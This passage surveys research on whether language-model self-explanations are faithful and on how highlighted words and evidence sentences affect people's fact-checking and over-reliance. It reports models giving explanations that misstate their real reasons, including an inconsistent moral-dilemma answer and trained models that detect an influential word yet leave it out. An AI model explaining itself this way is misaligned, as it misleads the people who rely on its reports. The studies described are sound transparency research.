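- **Randomness.** The same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice.
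- **Sensitivity to wording.** Removing a comma or asking for an explanation can change an answer, so a changed answer need not mean that the altered text was important.
- **Knowledge from training.** A model may still predict a sentiment after a program has removed every word that expresses one. It may also refuse to answer when the remaining text looks unnatural.

Researchers can respond to the first two objections with better controls, by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing the effect of removing the named words with the effect of removing unimportant ones. The third is only partly an objection to testing, because if a model names certain words as its reason and gives the same answer without them, the explanation may well be wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation. The answer may also stay the same because the remaining text contains redundant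 evidence.

They also doubt that self-explanations can be faithful, because a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. They propose judging explanations partly by whether they help people make decisions. For example, a model could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. But they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so their proposal still needs a way to measure faithfulness.

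### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) offer such a measure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Like Sun and colleagues' test of phrase pairs, it measures simulatability, but the observer must predict the model's answer to a similar input instead of the same one. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention this idea only in a footnote and leave it out of their argument.

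Mayne and colleagues turned tables of data into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease. A model gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for a second, real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. They did this with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

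gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the initial error rate, so a rise from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% on 7,000 pairs of records.

Using real records avoids the unnatural inputs that removal tests create. To estimate how much the randomness of answers could lower the scores, Mayne and colleagues also sampled many answers from two models and calculated the highest gain a perfect predictor could achieve. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with an actual gain of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

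The most relevant experiment replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If a self-explanation is only what any capable reader would write, the replacement should help as much as the original.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
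| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than another model's, which is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that other models lack. But another model's explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the useful information was available to a model that saw only the question and the answer.

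Although explanations helped on average, between 5.8% and 15.1% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

### One sentence or one word

The explanations in that study were free text about tables of data. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) applied the same idea to selected sentences and words. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. They gave GPT-5-mini the passage, a model's answer to one question and an explanation of that answer, and had it predict the model's answer to the other question.

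MExGen, a 2025 method that alters parts of the input and records how the output changes, selected the evidence. A fixed template presented the highest-scoring sentence, the highest-scoring word, or the sentence and its most important words. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
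|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| One sentence and its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| One word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Single words were practically useless for this purpose, and adding the top words to a sentence made it less helpful. This favours sentences, but the comparison is uneven because a sentence contains many words. The result is also limited to question answering, where the answer is often a phrase within the selected sentence. In an SNLI pair, a single word such as "sleeping" may be more informative to an observer.

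Self-explanations written after the answer improved predictions of a model's answers much less than sentences chosen by measuring their effect. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but part of its advantage may come from leaked answers. In one published example, the reasoning covers the same question whose answer GPT-5-mini had to predict. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so a large part of the reasoning concerned the task rather than Llama in particular.

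### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

If a model has some access to the causes of its answers, training might teach it to report them. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and a dataset of questions about social situations. They inserted a word into each input, much as in the tests of G-TEx, and checked whether the answer changed. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned a word that had changed the answer, or left out a word that had not.

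The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the model mentioned that word. Half of the inserted words had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the word would earn the reward only half the time and show no correlation. If a model mentions 40 of 50 words that changed the answer and 10 of 50 that did not, the correlation is 0.6.

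| Model | Correlation after training |
|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.404 |

Cheah and colleagues describe the scores before training as near zero. They also trained models on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" and report correlations of 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. They report the same two correlations for another training method, so the figures may contain an error.

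The other method trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned to do this about as well, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552. But when they explained their answers, they often left out the influential word. A model can therefore detect a word's influence and still omit the word from its explanation.

The rewarded models also did well on two datasets not used in training, but the skill barely carried over to other kinds of influence. Llama, trained only on inserted words, had a correlation of 0.178 when tested on hints. Qwen showed no similar effect, and neither did Llama when trained on hints and tested on inserted words.

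Another weakness of the reward is that Cheah and colleagues determined which words were influential before training and did not update these labels as the models changed. A trained model could therefore earn a reward for mentioning a word that had changed the original model's answer but no longer affected its own. Part of the improvement may come from the models' answers shifting to match the old labels. The training also covers only inserted words, so it does not directly check whether "married four times" was the model's real reason for its answer about an unaltered Crawford passage.

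## How people use highlighted words and evidence sentences

Removal tests can score a rationale without anyone reading it. Experiments with human readers measure whether the selected text helps them, and they do so in at least three ways. For the claim about Joan Crawford's four marriages, a rationale could help a reader to:

- judge correctly whether the claim is true;
- predict which verdict the model will give;
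- notice when the model's verdict is wrong.

Readers need different information to predict a model's verdicts than to judge whether a claim is true. If a classifier answers "supported" whenever a claim contains "four", highlighting that word helps a reader predict its verdicts but not judge the claim. Highlighting the evidence sentence helps the reader check the claim, but not anticipate what the classifier will answer.

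Readers can also judge more claims correctly with a model's help while failing to notice its mistakes. Researchers call accepting those mistakes over-reliance. If a model is right about 80 of 100 claims, a reader who would get 70 right alone can reach 80 by copying every verdict, but that reader then accepts all 20 of the model's mistakes, including some they would have avoided without help.

### Varying how much the reader sees

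In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output help people decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models are accurate. The fact-checker divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict and measured confidence as the share of runs that gave that verdict.

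The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. It was right about 60.5% of these, and people working alone did better, so readers had a chance to correct its mistakes.

There were ten groups of crowd workers, with an average of 72 people per group. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different version of the output. All the groups could search the web. The quotes were exact copies, usually a couple of sentences long, so they resemble sentence-level rationales. The table compares the accuracy of some of these groups with that of the group without help, counting only statistically significant differences.

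| Shown to the reader | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | no difference | no difference |
| Search results and quotes | better | no difference |
| Verdict | better | no difference |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | better | worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | no difference | no difference |

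Search results with quotes were the only help that significantly raised people's overall accuracy, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. On sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with the quotes, which is not a significant difference. The 71.3% and 61.5% figures for people without help imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, not the reported 69.3%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

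Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but lowered it when the verdict was wrong, which cancelled out the gain. Quotes alone may have avoided this problem because a fact-checker can find good evidence but misinterpret it, and a reader who sees only the evidence can still draw the right conclusion.

The benefit did not last in a later test with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Their accuracy without help on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, quotes no longer made a significant difference, and workers were less accurate when shown the full output with its confidence than when given no help.

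### Evidence beside a wrong verdict

An earlier experiment found a larger drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowd workers 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims using Wikipedia and made them hard to verify, and half were true. Some workers received ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, while others received a verdict and short explanation from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows the percentage of claims that people judged correctly, both overall and separately for claims where GPT-3.5 was right and where it was wrong.

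| Help | All claims | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 61 | 49 | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73 | 79 | 54 | 2.53 |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 74 | 87 | 35 | 1.01 |

Overall, people scored almost the same with paragraphs as with explanations, but those who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. Showing both reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy was no better than with the paragraphs alone. The ten paragraphs contained nearly 1,900 words on average. A few selected sentences would take less time to read, but the experiment did not test them.

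In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants eight claims each, with verdicts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For every claim, participants could click to open two evidence documents, then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of the model's uncertainty made with the CLUE method, and a third received neither.

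Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. For wrong verdicts, the share was 39.5% with explanations of the verdict, 32.1% with explanations of uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. These differences were not significant. Easy access to evidence did not prevent over-reliance. It may have reduced over-reliance, but this can't be tested because every group had the evidence. Choosing more research is also easier than identifying an error, because participants could choose it when they were merely unsure.

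Overall, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, whereas people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. The share was 83% among participants without a written explanation and 55–57% in the two groups with one, so some participants used the explanation in place of the evidence it was supposed to summarise.

### Predicting the model's verdict

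In several experiments on simulatability, another model predicts the explained model's answers. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, had people make the predictions, and also measured how well they judged the news. They recruited 220 crowd workers and analysed data from 201. Participants read headlines with related articles and selected 12 true stories to share. An AI assistant that was right three times out of four could advise them. For the last four stories, participants guessed the assistant's verdict before seeing it.

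Some participants saw only the assistant's verdict and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap that colours words by attribution score. Instead of the heatmap, others saw the three most important sentences of each article, along with scores for the articles and their sources. Another group saw all of these explanations.

The explanations did not clearly improve the share of true stories among those people shared or how well people predicted the assistant's verdict. Of the stories people shared, 68.4% were true without an assistant and 75.1% with an assistant and all the explanations, but this was not significantly better than showing the assistant's verdict alone. People guessed the verdict correctly 62.2% of the time with all the explanations and 54.7% with only the heatmap. Neither figure differed significantly from the result without explanations. People who predicted the assistant better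 also tended to share more true stories, but the correlation was only 0.31.

The heatmap did lower people's trust in the assistant. Those who saw it agreed with 51% of the assistant's verdicts, compared with about 70% in the other groups, and estimated its accuracy at 46%. Mohseni and colleagues regard the lower trust as appropriate because the assistant seemed to judge stories by keywords. But its actual accuracy was 75%, so people who rejected half of its verdicts must have rejected many correct ones, not just its errors.

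### No direct comparison of words and sentences

None of these experiments compares highlighted words with highlighted sentences for the same model and claims, and no study with human readers appears to have done so. Mohseni and colleagues came closest, but the participants who saw important sentences also saw scores for articles and sources. Hong and Roth compared a sentence with a word, but used GPT-5-mini as the reader instead of people.

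Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking*, showed 180 people political headlines with a label of "true" or "false" and mock-ups of different explanations. Three mock-ups marked words in the headline, in the styles of LIME, SHAP and attention, and another showed extracts from other news articles. Agreement with the label, on a scale from 1 to 4, averaged 3.49 with the SHAP display, 3.31 with the extracts, 3.24 with no explanation and 3.21 with the attention display.

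The difference between the SHAP display and the extracts was statistically significant, but Lim and Perrault advise against such comparisons. The two explanations looked different, and only the extracts added facts from outside the headline. The SHAP and attention displays are easier to compare because they used equivalent word scores. SHAP's higher agreement must therefore come from its presentation, which used separate colours for words that counted for and against the headline. The study measured agreement against the actual truth of each headline, so it does not show how people respond to wrong labels.

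A fair test would show one group the evidence sentence and another group only its decisive words, and give both groups the same access to the rest of the passage. It would include wrong verdicts and measure all three outcomes separately.

### How readers misread word highlights

Even when attribution scores are accurate, readers may misunderstand the colours that represent them. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from English reviews. Darker colours marked words that were supposedly more important to a model. Workers rated the importance of one word per sentence to the model, from 1 to 7.

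The researchers chose the colours at random, so a word's colour had no connection with its meaning or length. They then used a statistical model to separate the influence of the colour from that of other properties. If people had read the highlights as intended, only the colour would have mattered. It did have by far the strongest effect, but several other properties also changed the ratings:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may come from the larger coloured area behind a longer word.
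- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- **Order.** Ratings rose as workers saw more sentences.
- **Opinion.** Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings, probably because workers considered them important themselves.

The last effect could hide the faults that a highlight should reveal. One worker gave a red full stop 3 out of 7 because they didn't see why a full stop would matter. Some select-then-predict models do base their answer on a full stop, and a reader who dismisses that highlight will miss the problem.

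A second experiment used German sentences, and its 25 participants were told that the model was checking facts. The effects of word length, sentence length and order appeared again. Participants also rated numbers and expressions of time especially highly, so a reader might overestimate how much "four" mattered to a model judging the Crawford claim.

In a third experiment, with 60 participants and real attribution scores, the researchers replaced the colours with a bar chart that gave every word the same space. The effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained.

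Neighbouring words also affect how people interpret highlighted words. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), participants rated words in 150 Wikipedia sentences, again for a supposed fact-checking model. The analysis covers 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours based on SHAP scores.

With random colours, a neighbouring word's effect depended on whether the two words belonged together. In "New York", a dark "New" could make a paler "York" seem more important than its own colour indicated, while an unrelated dark neighbour made the paler word seem less important. Neighbours also influenced the ratings with SHAP scores, but in a different pattern, so one simple correction is unlikely to work for every explanation.

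These experiments used shades of colour. Readers can't misjudge shades when a rationale only marks words as kept or dropped, but they could still dismiss a word that seems irrelevant to them.

There appears to be no equivalent experiment on highlighted sentences. Long sentences might seem more important than short ones because they cover a larger area, but this is only a guess. In the closest study, Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the sources of their evidence documents. Some participants tried to infer a document's reliability from its language and format, especially from whether it contained statistics. This is a mistake about the quality of the evidence, whereas the word experiments measured mistakes about what influenced the model.

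### What fact-checkers need

Professional fact-checkers have to defend their verdicts in public, so they need more than highlighted text. Those interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) wanted explanations that trace how the system reached its verdict, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information. An evidence sentence provides specific evidence, but a few highlighted words do so only if the fact-checker can also see the text around them. Neither shows what information is missing.

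Sources are also critical to how fact-checkers decide, and other readers want them. Warren and colleagues' participants often complained that the evidence documents did not name their sources. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, summarizes another user study of AI fact-checking in which participants made similar requests, including for publication dates and citations. In that study, both highlighted features and written explanations made the system seem easier to understand and more useful, but they did not consistently make people's verdicts more accurate and sometimes made people overconfident.
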